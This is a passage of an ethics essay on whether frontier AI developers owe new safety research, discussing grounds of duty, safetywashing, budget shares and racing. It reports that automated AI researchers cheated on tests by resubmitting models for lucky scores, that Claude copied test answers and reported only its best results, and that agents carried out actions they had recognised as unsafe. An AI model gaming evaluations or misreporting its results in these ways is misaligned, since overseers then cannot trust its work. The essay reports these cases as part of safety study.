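The AI's advantage over human researchers is smaller than it looks. Chen and colleagues asked 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures, and the best AI method beat the best human one on all seven. But each person had at most eight hours and no scores to guide revisions. The AI's figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck. For deception, Anthropic compares the AI's 85% with 20% for people, but the 20% is an average over six researchers, and the best AI method did only about 20% better than the best human proposal.

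Running one AI researcher costs about $4 an hour in model fees, so running five for 48 hours would cost $960, plus chip rental. Anthropic has also released the software that runs them. A university department could afford this, which weakens the claim that only frontier developers can advance safety methods. The low cost also weakens any developer's excuse that such research is too expensive.

Outsiders could not take over all of this work, however. The AI researchers were a frontier developer's product, and the developer could withdraw it or raise its price. Only Anthropic could have run the most realistic trial, in which a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, spent 60 hours correcting an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The 65% figure may be too high, because Sonnet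 5 was optimising against the same audit that produced the score.

The approach also works only where a good test already exists. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to research whose quality is hard for people to judge, and that some failures are too rare or too new to have a test. The title of their blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, is bolder than these limits justify. Even with good tests, the AI cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance.

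Capacity therefore supports a duty to produce new safety methods, most strongly for problems that need access to unreleased models or the judgement of scarce experts. But it gives developers a special duty only while others cannot do the work, and developers partly control how long that lasts.

### Knowledge

As the poisoned drink example showed, everyone has a general duty to warn others of dangers they know about. American law requires more of manufacturers. Clarence Borel installed asbestos insulation in Texas from 1936 until 1969, developed asbestosis and then a cancer called mesothelioma, and died before his case came to trial. In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against the companies that had made the insulation. The court held manufacturers to the knowledge and skill of an expert, so they must keep up with the science and are presumed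 to know its findings.

The court added that a manufacturer has a duty to test its product, and that "the extent of research and experiment must be commensurate with the dangers involved". The evidence suggested that none of the companies had tested how their insulation affected the people who installed it. If a company had to act only on the dangers it knew about, it could avoid responsibility by not testing.

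Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, also look beyond actual knowledge, arguing that developers are morally responsible for uses of their systems they could reasonably have foreseen, including military uses they never intended. If I throw a rock at your head, I can't escape blame by refusing to think about where it will land. But suppose a machine kills a stranger whenever I take ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds. If I have no idea it exists, I am not to blame for the death. Borel's rule has a similar limit, because even an expert cannot know what nobody could have discovered.

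But knowledge probably does not create these duties. An independent toxicologist in 1960 might have known more about asbestos than anyone at Fibreboard. She should perhaps have published a warning, but she had no duty to spend her own money testing Fibreboard's products. The company had that duty because it made and sold them. The law holds a manufacturer to the standard of expert knowledge because it puts a product into the world. The appeal to knowledge therefore passes the swap test only by relying on the argument about creating risk.

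Knowledge helps specify what a developer owes, beginning with disclosure. Dent (2018), in *Ethical Considerations for AI Researchers*, argues that when the buyers of a system cannot judge it, those who hold the information must be open about it. He cites two researchers who filed 42 public-records requests in 23 American states about software that governments used to help make decisions. Only one jurisdiction could supply information about the algorithms and how their makers had developed them. The developer of a frontier model is often the first to learn of a fault in it. Anthropic, for instance, says it recently found that Claude can cheat in research by copying test answers from a remote server and reporting only its best results.

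The duty to test may require more of AI developers than it did of asbestos insulation companies. Those companies could have examined workers' lungs with methods that doctors already used. As explained earlier, AI developers have no equally reliable way to find out what a model will do. If the effort put into testing must match the danger and the existing tests are poor, a developer has to work on better tests, which are themselves safety methods.

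Borel's reasoning does not extend as easily to inventing new ways of controlling a model's behavior. The court faulted the companies for not warning workers about the insulation, and they could have given that warning without inventing a harmless substitute. Trusilo and Danks also ask mainly for precautions they consider already feasible, such as having people with varied perspectives test a system's capabilities, digitally watermarking the model's weights and monitoring its use in conflicts.

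### Profit

It seems unfair for one party to take the gains from a risky activity and leave others with the danger. On this view, whoever profits should pay to reduce the risk. Schuett and colleagues say frontier developers have millions of customers and market values in the billions, so these companies can afford to pay.

However, gaining from a danger cannot be enough by itself to create the duty. A security firm may win customers because criminals use AI to break into computers, but nobody would expect it to pay for making AI models safer. The principle is more plausible when the same party imposes the risk and gains from it. Even then, accounting profit is the wrong measure of gain. A developer that spent all its revenue on bigger models would make no profit, but it would be strange if its duty disappeared, since its founders and staff would still have gained salaries, influence and potentially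 valuable shares.

If we count gains in this wider sense, investors owe something too. They choose to finance the activity, and limited liability means that they can lose only what they put in, however much damage the company does. They therefore receive a large part of the reward but bear very little of the loss from a catastrophe. Investors can contribute without running laboratories of their own, by accepting lower returns while the company pays for safety research. Pushing the company to cut that research is harder to justify.

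Suppliers of chips and computing power also gain from the race to build larger models. The principle gives no reason to exempt them or a government that taxes them all.

Users also gain, but most gain little. Someone who gets a recipe from a chatbot might owe a fraction of a penny, which the company could include in its price. A business that replaces half its office staff with AI gains far more and should contribute more. A farmer who has never used a chatbot would owe nothing, even though she bears the same risk of a catastrophe as everyone else.

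A duty based on profit falls on many people, with developers and their investors among those who owe the most. It requires only money, which any competent researcher could spend. A levy on AI revenue that paid for university research would fully satisfy the duty, even if no developer ever produced a new method. The duty also extends to people who have left the industry with their gains, so an early investor who has sold his shares may still owe part of the money.

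### Profession

Doctors, lawyers and engineers accept duties that other people do not have, and Dent thinks AI researchers should see themselves similarly. He quotes a modern version of the Hippocratic oath in which a doctor recognises "special obligations to all my fellow human beings". An obligation that broad fits the scale of AI fairly well, whereas most professional duties are owed to a client or a patient.

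The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society for computer scientists, says in its 2018 code of ethics that members should take extraordinary care to identify and reduce risks in machine learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, members must keep reassessing them while it is in use, or the system "should not be deployed". The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers, an American body, requires engineers to put the public's safety, health and welfare first. An engineer whose judgement is overruled in a way that endangers life must notify the employer or client, and any other appropriate authority.

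These codes require caution, honesty and sometimes refusal, but neither plainly requires members to invent better methods of protecting people. An engineer who finds that no known design will make a bridge safe can decline to build it without breaching her professional duties. The American Medical Association's principles come closer to supporting the argument, since they require a physician to "study, apply, and advance scientific knowledge". Yet a family doctor who never publishes anything is not usually considered a bad doctor. The profession as a whole has to advance medicine, with some members doing research and others treating patients.

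AI research is probably not a profession in this sense. Surgeons need a licence and can lose it, whereas anyone may train a neural network, and a researcher whom the ACM expels can keep working. Attempts to move software towards the engineering model have made little progress. The American council that sets licensing examinations for engineers introduced one for software in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 candidates had taken it.

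Someone without a licence can still have a professional's duties. A man who secretly practised surgery without one would owe his patients a surgeon's care because their lives depended on him, and people who build systems that others depend on might have a similar duty. But this reply bases the duty on dependence, as Goodin does, rather than on membership of a profession.

A professional duty also belongs to a person, while the claim under examination is about companies. The head of a laboratory cannot meet the duty for her staff. A researcher who works on advertising may be unable to meet it by doing safety research, because his employer decides what he works on, but he can speak up, refuse dangerous work or leave. Most of the duty ends when he leaves, though he may still have to report a danger he learned about in the job. Professional duty gives individual researchers good reason to insist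 on careful testing, but it adds little to the case that their employers must advance safety methods.

### Promises

Promises easily pass the swap test, and OpenAI made something very like a promise in its 2018 Charter. The Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI wrote that it was "committed to doing the research required to make AGI safe" and to getting such research widely adopted by other AI developers. It also said that its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity, and that it would stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared similar values, cared about safety and came close to building AGI first.

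This promise is the most direct ground for the duty to advance safety methods. It was a commitment to do whatever research safety required, beyond applying known safeguards, and to help others use the results.

Anthropic's stated mission is looser. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose, which is "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...". A company could claim to develop AI responsibly by applying the best known safeguards and waiting when they were inadequate. But Anthropic also calls itself an AI safety and research company, and anyone who joined or funded it on that basis could reasonably expect it to produce some safety research.

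Companies often state commitments that nobody takes for promises. A brewery that declares its commitment to a greener planet, for example, has not promised anyone that it will do climate research. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), explains the duty to keep a promise by the expectation it creates. On his account, a person who deliberately assures someone that he will do something, knowing that she wants this assurance, must do it unless she releases him. The Charter's wording is specific enough to create such expectations in people who had reason to care about it. A donor might have given money to OpenAI, then a non-profit organisation, because of the Charter. For the same reason, a researcher might have turned down a university post, or a legislator might have decided that a law could wait.

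The Charter names humanity as the beneficiary, but most people have never read it, and it is hard to see how OpenAI could have given an assurance to a farmer who has not heard of the company. The strongest claims probably belong to a few thousand people, and they differ in kind. The donor could say that the company had misused his gift, while the legislator could say only that it had misled her.

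A company should be able to revise a public statement of policy when it learns more, so the rule for promises between friends is too strict here. If you promise to remind a friend about Lent, only he can release you. Nobody has the authority to release OpenAI on behalf of humanity, so the same rule would seem to bind it for ever. A better comparison is with a volunteer lifeboat crew that announces that it will cover a bay. If the neighbouring crew disbands as a result, the volunteers may still give up eventually, but they have to announce it in good time and keep going out until someone else can take over. A developer that wanted to drop its commitment to safety research would similarly owe people notice, reasons and help with a handover.

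A company's commitment, like its debts, still binds it after a change of management. Collins, in *Distributing States' Duties*, reports a growing consensus among philosophers that states can bear duties as agents distinct from their members, partly because their decision-making procedures are distinct. Companies have such procedures too, so the same reasoning applies to them.

The main weakness of basing the duty on promises is that they bind only the companies that make them. A rival that builds equally dangerous models but promises nothing would owe nothing on this basis. If critics relied on promises alone, developers would have a reason not to make any. Promises can add to or clarify a duty that developers already have for another reason, but they cannot create one for the whole industry.

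### What experts think

Many specialists agree that developers have a large share of the responsibility. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk, from fraud to systems with dangerous capabilities. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's ratings and reasons, and may then change their answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which took place between September and November 2025.

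The experts rated how responsible each of seven groups was for addressing each of 24 risks, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). Developers of general-purpose AI received median ratings of 4 to 5 on nearly all the risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies did on most of them. Members of the public affected by AI mostly received 2 to 3, although the experts considered them among the most vulnerable. One expert compared developers to social media platforms, and thought the platforms should bear more blame for misinformation than the people who share it. Another thought governments had even more responsibility than companies, because protecting the public ultimately falls to them.

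Saeri and colleagues defined a group's responsibility as a mixture of how far it ought to take the lead, how far it has the skills and resources, and how far it causes or contributes to the harm. Each expert gave a single rating covering all three. A 5 for developers might therefore mean that they have a strong moral duty, or mainly that they have the best engineers. Using these ratings to show that capacity creates a duty would be circular, because their definition of responsibility already includes capacity.

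The panel may not represent experts in general either. Some members put themselves forward, 79% came from Europe or North America, and members rated only the risks they claimed expertise in. People who choose to study a risk may worry about it more than others do.

Even with a better sample, agreement among experts would not prove that developers have a duty. Astronomers' agreement about an asteroid's path is good evidence because they have measured the path and would notice if they were wrong, but no measurement would correct a panel that was wrong about what companies owe. Saeri and colleagues describe the disagreements about responsibility as largely normative, meaning that they concern values and that more data would not settle them. The ratings are still useful evidence of what specialists expect from developers. They also lend some support to the factual premises about who causes the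 risks and who can reduce them, because AI experts know more than other people about those matters.

The experts were also rating responsibility for "addressing" a risk, which could mean applying a filter, delaying a release or supporting a new law. They gave developers high ratings even for some risks that safety research would do little to reduce. We can't tell from a rating of 5 whether an expert thought developers had to discover anything.

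### The grounds compared

Several grounds can apply to the same company. A developer that creates a danger, profits from it and has promised to reduce it has a weaker excuse than one to which only one ground applies. But knowledge and profit get much of their force from the fact that the company imposes the risk, so we should be careful not to count that fact more than once when we add up the grounds. The table includes creating risk for comparison.

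| Ground | Whom it picks out | Does it reach new safety methods? | Does it survive leaving the industry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating risk | Companies that expose others to danger | Yes, if known methods are inadequate and the company carries on | In part, for dangers left behind |
| Capacity | Whoever can do the research well at a bearable cost, including governments and universities | Yes, though funding others and giving them access may be enough | Only while the ability lasts |
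| Knowledge | Makers of a product; for warnings, anyone who knows of the danger | Yes for better tests, but hardly for better ways to control a model | The duty to warn does, but most of the duty to test does not |
| Profit | Developers and investors, then suppliers, governments and heavy users | Only by paying for them | Yes, for gains already made |
| Profession | Individual researchers and engineers | Rarely, since the codes mostly require care, honesty and refusal | Mostly not, apart from reporting known dangers |
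| Promise | Companies that have made one | Yes, if the wording covers research, as OpenAI's does | Depends on the wording, but at least notice and a handover |

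## What the duty requires: which work, how much, and shared with whom

If a developer has a duty to do safety research because it puts other people in danger, only research that reduces the danger to those people can count towards that duty. The developer's motive doesn't matter, since making models safer to please customers still makes them safer. But much of the work that makes a model safer also makes it more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm when something goes wrong.

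### Which work counts

Training a model to follow instructions more exactly makes it less likely to delete a stranger's files by mistake, but also more useful to a fraudster, and the company would have paid for the improvement anyway because customers want it. A method that stops a model from helping someone design a virus gives paying customers almost nothing, and nearly all the benefit goes to people who may never use the model. Most research falls somewhere between these cases, so anyone judging a project has to ask how much danger it removes and how much capability it adds.

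In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues list problems that they do not expect bigger models to solve. Developers need ways to oversee models whose false answers look convincing, keep models predictable in new situations, understand their inner workings, and tell whether a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test. The list is broader than what many people mean by safety, because it also includes reducing bias and helping the rest of society defend itself against AI-assisted attacks.

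Companies have studied some of these problems more than others. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) counted nine company papers on safety evaluations, three on honesty, two on designing systems to be safe from the start and none on the dangers of several AI systems interacting. The count is two years old and doesn't measure the papers' quality. But if no company studies a problem, commercial motives are probably too weak to get it studied, and a duty would make the most difference there.

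### Safetywashing

Developers often report progress on safety as scores on benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether these scores measure anything apart from general ability. They combined 26 chat models' results on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation between the models. They then ranked the same models on each safety benchmark and calculated how closely that ranking matched the ranking by capability. A result of 100% means that the rankings match exactly, 0% means that they are unrelated, and a negative figure means that more capable models tend to score worse on the safety benchmark.

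Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises everyday moral considerations, correlated with it at 82%, and TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, at 81%. Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at only about 68% on average. A company could therefore train a larger model, see its ETHICS score rise and announce progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing, and they think it can happen without intent to mislead, for instance when people assume that whatever a safety team publishes must be safety research.

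The way researchers calculate a score can also affect how closely it correlates with accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure of how well a model judges its own uncertainty, also rewards correct answers, and its correlation with accuracy was 95.5%. When Ren and colleagues used a measure that left accuracy out, the correlation fell to 20%.

More capable models flattered users more (−67%) and knew more that could help someone make weapons or attack computers (−81% to −88%). Attackers could also get round their safety training somewhat more easily by rewording requests, which is known as jailbreaking. Building bigger models will not solve these problems, so extra safety research is most clearly needed here.

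A high correlation does not prove that a method is worthless. If a technique makes a model more truthful without changing its other abilities, it is an advance, even though larger models tend to be more truthful. Ren and colleagues accept that researchers can check for this by holding the model fixed, but they have little faith in a norm of doing so. They complain that Google DeepMind has reported scores on a bias test as a safety result, although those scores rise with capability and the designers had included the test only for comparison.

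The models in that study are now old, but later work gives more reasons to distrust a single safety score. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one benchmark, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 out of 1, beating five of the 21 models tested. The headline score also had a 76% correlation with general knowledge, but the correlation was only 16% when Wang and colleagues counted only how often a model recognised harmless records as harmless.

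The benchmarks also ranked the same 18 models very differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, completed less of the harmful tasks than any other model and so ranked first on that benchmark, but it was the worst at recognising harmless records. The harmful-task score doesn't distinguish refusal from incompetence, so a weak model can look safe because it is unable to do the tasks.

*Safetywashing* dealt mainly with chat models, but similar problems seem to affect agents. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports early signs that more capable agents are easier to attack or more likely to misbehave on their own. In several benchmarks, agents carried out actions they had recognised as unsafe. Adding safety instructions to the prompt reduced unsafe behaviour by only 5–10%, which suggests that simple, known precautions will not be enough.

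A developer's duty might include better measurement. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% test only for already defined risks. Most report simple pass rates, and only 36 distinguish harms by severity. On the others, an insult can count as much as instructions for making a nerve agent.

A claimed advance is more convincing if the company has compared the same model with and without the method and reported the effect on the model's general abilities. It also helps if at least one test was hidden from the researchers while they developed the method. The experiment with automated safety researchers described earlier met these conditions fairly well. A rise in safety scores from one year's model to the next does not meet them, because so much else differs between the two models.

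### A fixed share

People who agree on which work counts can still disagree about how much of it a developer owes. The duty might require a fixed share of the developer's resources, a share that grows with the danger, or as much spending as still brings worthwhile results. It might also require the developer to stop advancing capability until adequate safety methods exist.

The best-known proposal for a fixed share comes from Bengio and colleagues, who call on "major tech companies and public funders" to give at least one third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. They describe this as comparable to spending on capabilities, and contrast it with an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety. Their paper came out as a preprint in 2023 and in *Science* in 2024.

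A fixed share has the great advantage that a company cannot argue it down by persuading itself that its next model is harmless. If every developer gives the same share, none falls far behind the others as a result. But Bengio and colleagues do not derive their figure of one third, and their reasons would support a quarter or a half about equally well. A third may be far too much for a company with modest models, and far less than is needed from one that is close to building something uncontrollable.

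The duty must also specify what the share is a percentage of. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to give safety 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. If a company's computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes of the industry, 20% of what it has today is only 5% of what it will have in a year.

A company might also reach a third by relabelling other work, for example by counting all its training on human feedback as safety work, without producing any new safety findings. Gan notes that cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but that it is harder to tell safety research from capability research.

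### What a larger share might buy

A simple model gives some idea of what is at stake between 5% and a third. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses *s* for the share of a developer's computing power that goes to safety research, and assumes that the company learns at the speed

*y* = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(*s* / 0.05).

At a share of 5%, *y* is 1, which is the reference speed. Half of the learning at that speed needs no dedicated computing power, because a company learns from studying the models it has released. The other half has diminishing returns, so a company must quadruple its share to double that half.

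In a year at the reference speed, the company gains about 1.03 units of safety knowledge. This knowledge reduces the hazard, which is the monthly rate at which catastrophe strikes if it hasn't struck already. After a year, the hazard at every later stage is

*e*<sup>−1.03*y*</sup>

of what it would have been without that year's learning. For a 5% share this comes to about 0.36. For a 20% share, √(0.20/0.05) is 2, so *y* is 1.5 and the result is about 0.21. For one third it is about 0.16. Gan gives the first of these figures, and the rest of the table follows from the formula. The last two columns each change one assumption.

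| Safety share of computing power | Learning speed *y* | Hazard left after a year | Hazard left if research is half as productive | Hazard left if all learning needs dedicated computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 20% | 1.50 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| One third | 1.79 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.07 |

Raising safety's share of computing power from 5% to 20% removes about 40% of the remaining hazard, and raising it from 20% to a third removes about a quarter of what is then left. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan starts with a company that gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. If all the extra computing power for safety comes from the customers' share, Gan's formula for their losses implies that a 20% safety share takes away about 18% of the services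 they would have had during the period of rapid progress. A share of one third takes away about 39%, so the second increase takes more from customers than the first and removes less of the hazard.

These results are not estimates of real risk. Gan assumed the square root, the free half and the 5% starting point, and set the speed of learning so that a 12-month pause in capability research would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Those two percentages are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The table shows how much the results depend on the assumptions. If research is half as productive, a company that devotes a third of its computing power to safety ends the year with more hazard than a company devoting 5% does in the original model.

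The formula also assumes that knowledge never goes out of date. If methods that work on this year's models fail on next year's, every figure in the table is too optimistic. The formula makes learning depend on the share rather than the amount, so a company with ten times the chips learns no faster, which seems unlikely. It also leaves out rivals, who in Gan's model of racing speed up as the risk falls.

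### A share that grows with the danger

A court told asbestos manufacturers that their research must be commensurate with the danger. By the same principle, the share of work devoted to safety could vary between AI developers. Bengio and colleagues favour something similar for regulation, with strict requirements that take effect when models reach certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. A variable share fits a duty based on imposed risk better than a fixed one does, because a company with very limited models would owe little safety work, while one with dangerous models would owe more than a third.

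One problem is that somebody has to measure the danger, usually with the inadequate tests that the research is supposed to improve. A company could keep its share low by testing less thoroughly. The other problem is that a company waiting for the danger before raising its share could have very little time to learn anything. In Gan's scenario, AI goes from automating programming to surpassing the best human experts in 18 months. Three quarters of the hazard comes in the second half of that rise in capability, which takes only about three months because progress accelerates.

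Gan therefore finds that safety research should get the most computing power relative to customers near the start, since knowledge gained early protects against everything that comes later. In the scenario, this schedule cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, while customers lose 11.5% of their services during the period. This result also depends on assumptions, including that the danger ends once AI surpasses the experts. Some economic growth models imply the opposite, that the share spent on safety should rise as society gets richer.

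The best version of this standard ties the share to the danger of the models a company plans to build. A developer that expects to train a far more capable system in two years would owe the research now. It would also be less able to benefit from ignorance about its present models, though outsiders would need to scrutinize its forecasts.

### Spending until the next unit buys too little

Economists would usually say that a developer should go on spending until another dollar does less good on safety than it would elsewhere. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, works this out for a whole economy. If *s* is now the share of income that people spend on reducing the risk of extinction, the best choice satisfies

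*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests 0.01 as a cautious figure. He takes the risk to be 1%. He puts the value of an average American's remaining life at 180 times a year's consumption, based on the figure of about $10 million that American agencies use in safety policy. Multiplying the three numbers gives 1.8%.

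That is a lower bound. In his fuller model, the right amount to spend under baseline assumptions is 15.8% of national income every year for a decade, and the average over many combinations of assumptions is above 8%. He counts only the interests of people alive today, so concern for future generations would raise these figures. Halving the baseline risk to 0.5% lowers the baseline amount to 8.3%. If the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it, the right amount can be zero.

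A developer applying this standard has to count harm to outsiders in full, because a company that counted only its own losses would stop far too early. The last step in Gan's table raises the safety share from 20% to one third. If the chance of extinction without any safety learning were 1%, this step would reduce it by about 0.055 percentage points, preventing 4.4 million expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. If the chance were one in a million, the step would save 440 expected lives, worth $4.4 billion at $10 million each, and a large developer might well have to pay more than that for the extra computing power. The step is therefore clearly a duty at the higher probability but doubtful at the lower one, and nobody knows the actual probability.

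The rule also gives a strange result when research is hopeless. If no amount of spending would reduce the danger, then under the rule a developer should spend nothing on research and may still build the system. Jones calculates how much to spend on the assumption that people will develop AI, so he leaves out the option of stopping. A developer can stop, so anyone judging its conduct has to consider that option.

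### No further capability until the methods exist

The last standard sets a condition instead of an amount. A developer may not train a more capable model until it can show that its methods will keep the danger acceptably low. *Affirmative safety* (2024) notes that high-risk industries with mature risk management already put the burden of proof on the company. Aviation and medical device companies make safety cases, which Bengio and colleagues describe as structured arguments that identify hazards, explain the precautions and make claims that evidence could refute. They want AI developers to make safety cases too, and governments to be ready to halt development until adequate protections exist.

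Requiring developers to show that a system is safe before they build it fits the argument from imposed risk best. It gives a company that wants to build the next model a strong reason to do the research, without anyone having to decide what percentage of resources is enough. It also demands the most for dangerous systems because, as Bengio and colleagues note, it is easier to show that a system is safe when it can't do very much.

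But like Häggström's demand for proof, this condition would amount to a ban for now. Some failures may appear only in models more capable than today's, so a company could not be sure its methods would work until it had built the model it needed permission to build. A company that halted would also still have a duty to repair models already in use, and it could halt without doing any research. In Gan's scenario, the year's pause helps because safety research continues, and the probability of catastrophe afterwards is still 40%.

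These standards can work together because they fail in different circumstances. A fixed minimum share of the budget is crude, but outsiders can check it, and it makes a company start early. Making further capability gains conditional on safety progress covers cases where the research isn't producing what is needed. A developer that spends a third of its budget on safety but builds a system it cannot control has not met its duty. Above the minimum, spending should rise with the danger of the models a company plans to build, for as long as more spending brings results.

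### Sharing methods with rivals

A safety method that one company keeps to itself protects people only from that company's models, so if the method is good, someone may die because a rival didn't know about it.

The argument from imposed risk requires developers to make their own systems safe, just as a tiger's owner has to cage only his own tiger. It does not quite establish a duty to share safety methods. But if a developer has found a much better method and could easily explain it to others, the general duty to help when doing so requires little sacrifice seems to require sharing it. Some developers also have a more specific duty. OpenAI's Charter, for example, committed the company to getting safety research widely adopted.

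The usual example of this kind of sharing is the three-point seat belt. Volvo introduced Nils Bohlin's design in 1959 and, by its own account, let other manufacturers use the patent without charge. Volvo gave up licence fees and a selling point, and the belt protected people in other companies' cars. AI developers have harder decisions to make because a safety method, unlike a seat belt, may help an attacker or improve a competitor's product in ways other than safety.

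Companies have less to lose commercially from sharing safety methods than it may seem. They lose most by sharing methods that also make models more useful, such as training on human feedback, but that work has the weakest claim to count as safety research. A way of removing knowledge about viruses from a model gives a company little advantage over its rivals, so the company loses little by sharing it. An exception is a company that sells itself on trust, which may want to keep even its pure safety methods private. It could reasonably ask for credit, or perhaps a delay, but it is hard to see how it could justify leaving people exposed to a serious danger to keep a marketing advantage.

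Misuse is a better reason for holding something back. If a company publishes the exact rules of a filter, attackers can work out what it misses, and if it publishes a collection of successful attacks, they can use them until developers fix the weaknesses. Software companies have long faced this problem with security flaws, and often tell the affected firms first and the public later. AI developers could give sensitive findings to rivals and government testers before publishing them. They could usually publish a defence without publishing every attack it stops.

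Competition law makes it somewhat harder for rivals to work together. Gan reports that, under American guidance, a "rule of reason" applies to qualifying joint ventures and work on technical standards, which means weighing benefits against harms to competition. Six AI and chip companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards when they signed a White House safety accord in September 2026, and lawyers have warned that this may raise antitrust concerns. Gan thinks the law could treat agreements on safety differently from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless. The worry applies much less to a company that only publishes a method, since it has made no agreement with anyone.

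Developers do share some tools. In 2026, for example, Anthropic released software for automated safety researchers. The release was only partly free, since the researchers in the experiment were copies of a model that users have to pay for, but it shows that a company can give away a recent safety tool and stay in business.

It seems fair to expect developers to publish safety methods unless they can give a specific reason for withholding them. Whether to publish methods that help others build more capable models is a separate question, even if the developer calls them safety research.

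### Could better methods raise the total risk?

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne present an argument that more and better safety research could be harmful. In their analogy, you are watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks you for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so you should refuse, because with it she may die instead of breaking a few bones.

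Their argument about AI has the same structure:

1. AI will at some point fail badly.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. If we provide safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. We should not do what we expect to make things worse.
5. So we should not provide safety measures.

They define a failure as something like an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They do not object to sterilising surgical instruments or locking doors, because sterilised instruments do not obviously become more dangerous over time and locking doors does not make burglars more powerful. They also present the argument as a puzzle, since its reasoning seems sound but its conclusion is implausible, and ask which premise we should give up.

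Cappelen and colleagues argue, against optimists who deny that failure is certain, that every safety measure depends on fallible people and equipment. Near-perfect safety also gets harder and harder to achieve, while doing damage takes no precision. Even if AI's power to protect people grew as fast as its power to harm them, the balance would fluctuate, and safety could fail during a single bad moment.

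These are good reasons to doubt that safety will ever be perfect, but the first premise requires failure to be certain or nearly certain. Suppose that without safety methods a failure is certain and would kill a million people. With them, it would come later and kill 1.5 million, but would have only a 50% chance of ever happening. Safety methods would then reduce expected deaths from a million to 750,000, although the failure itself would be worse. Cappelen and colleagues call their main version of the argument non-deterministic, yet it still assumes that a failure will occur. Their reasons make this plausible only if companies go on building more powerful systems indefinitely. Companies could instead stop, as a climber can come down, and Cappelen and colleagues mention a decision not to build such systems as a reply worth exploring.

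Another reply is that AI will fail, but developers can try to limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to ordinary measures that do this, such as an antiviral drug for someone an AI system is about to infect. They doubt that such measures could cope with the largest disasters, and worry that some would also delay the first failure until AI was more powerful. But they concede that handles fixed to the cliff, which a climber can grab as she falls, might be a great idea. A method that lets a company quickly shut down a misbehaving model is more like a handle than like chalk.

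The argument's focus on the first failure is also questionable. Cappelen and colleagues discuss an example in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. If you do, the first attack to succeed will be much larger, but you should obviously save the village anyway. They reply that with AI we can't be sure the later disasters are inevitable, and that an early disaster might make people more careful. That is possible, but it is a poor reason not to protect the people the early disaster would kill.

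The third premise concerns how companies behave. Better methods may attract investment and make developers bolder. In Gan's model, racing companies speed up as the risk falls, though the total risk still goes down in the cases Gan calculates. The premise is most plausible for work that mainly lets a company release a stronger model sooner, and least plausible for tests that show when it should stop. So a developer that intends to use every safety improvement to justify building something more powerful cannot assume that its research makes anyone safer. The objection is much weaker if the developer also agrees to wait until its methods are good enough for the next model.

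## What competition does to a company's incentives for safety work

A developer can accept that it has a duty to do safety research, want to do it, and still do too little because its rivals may use the time to get ahead. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he said, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, would have preferred that as well but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and examines why such an agreement is so hard to get.

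Researchers have built several models of such races. The models are too simple to predict what any particular company will do, but they are useful for working out the conditions under which competition would or would not displace safety work.

### A race in which caution costs speed

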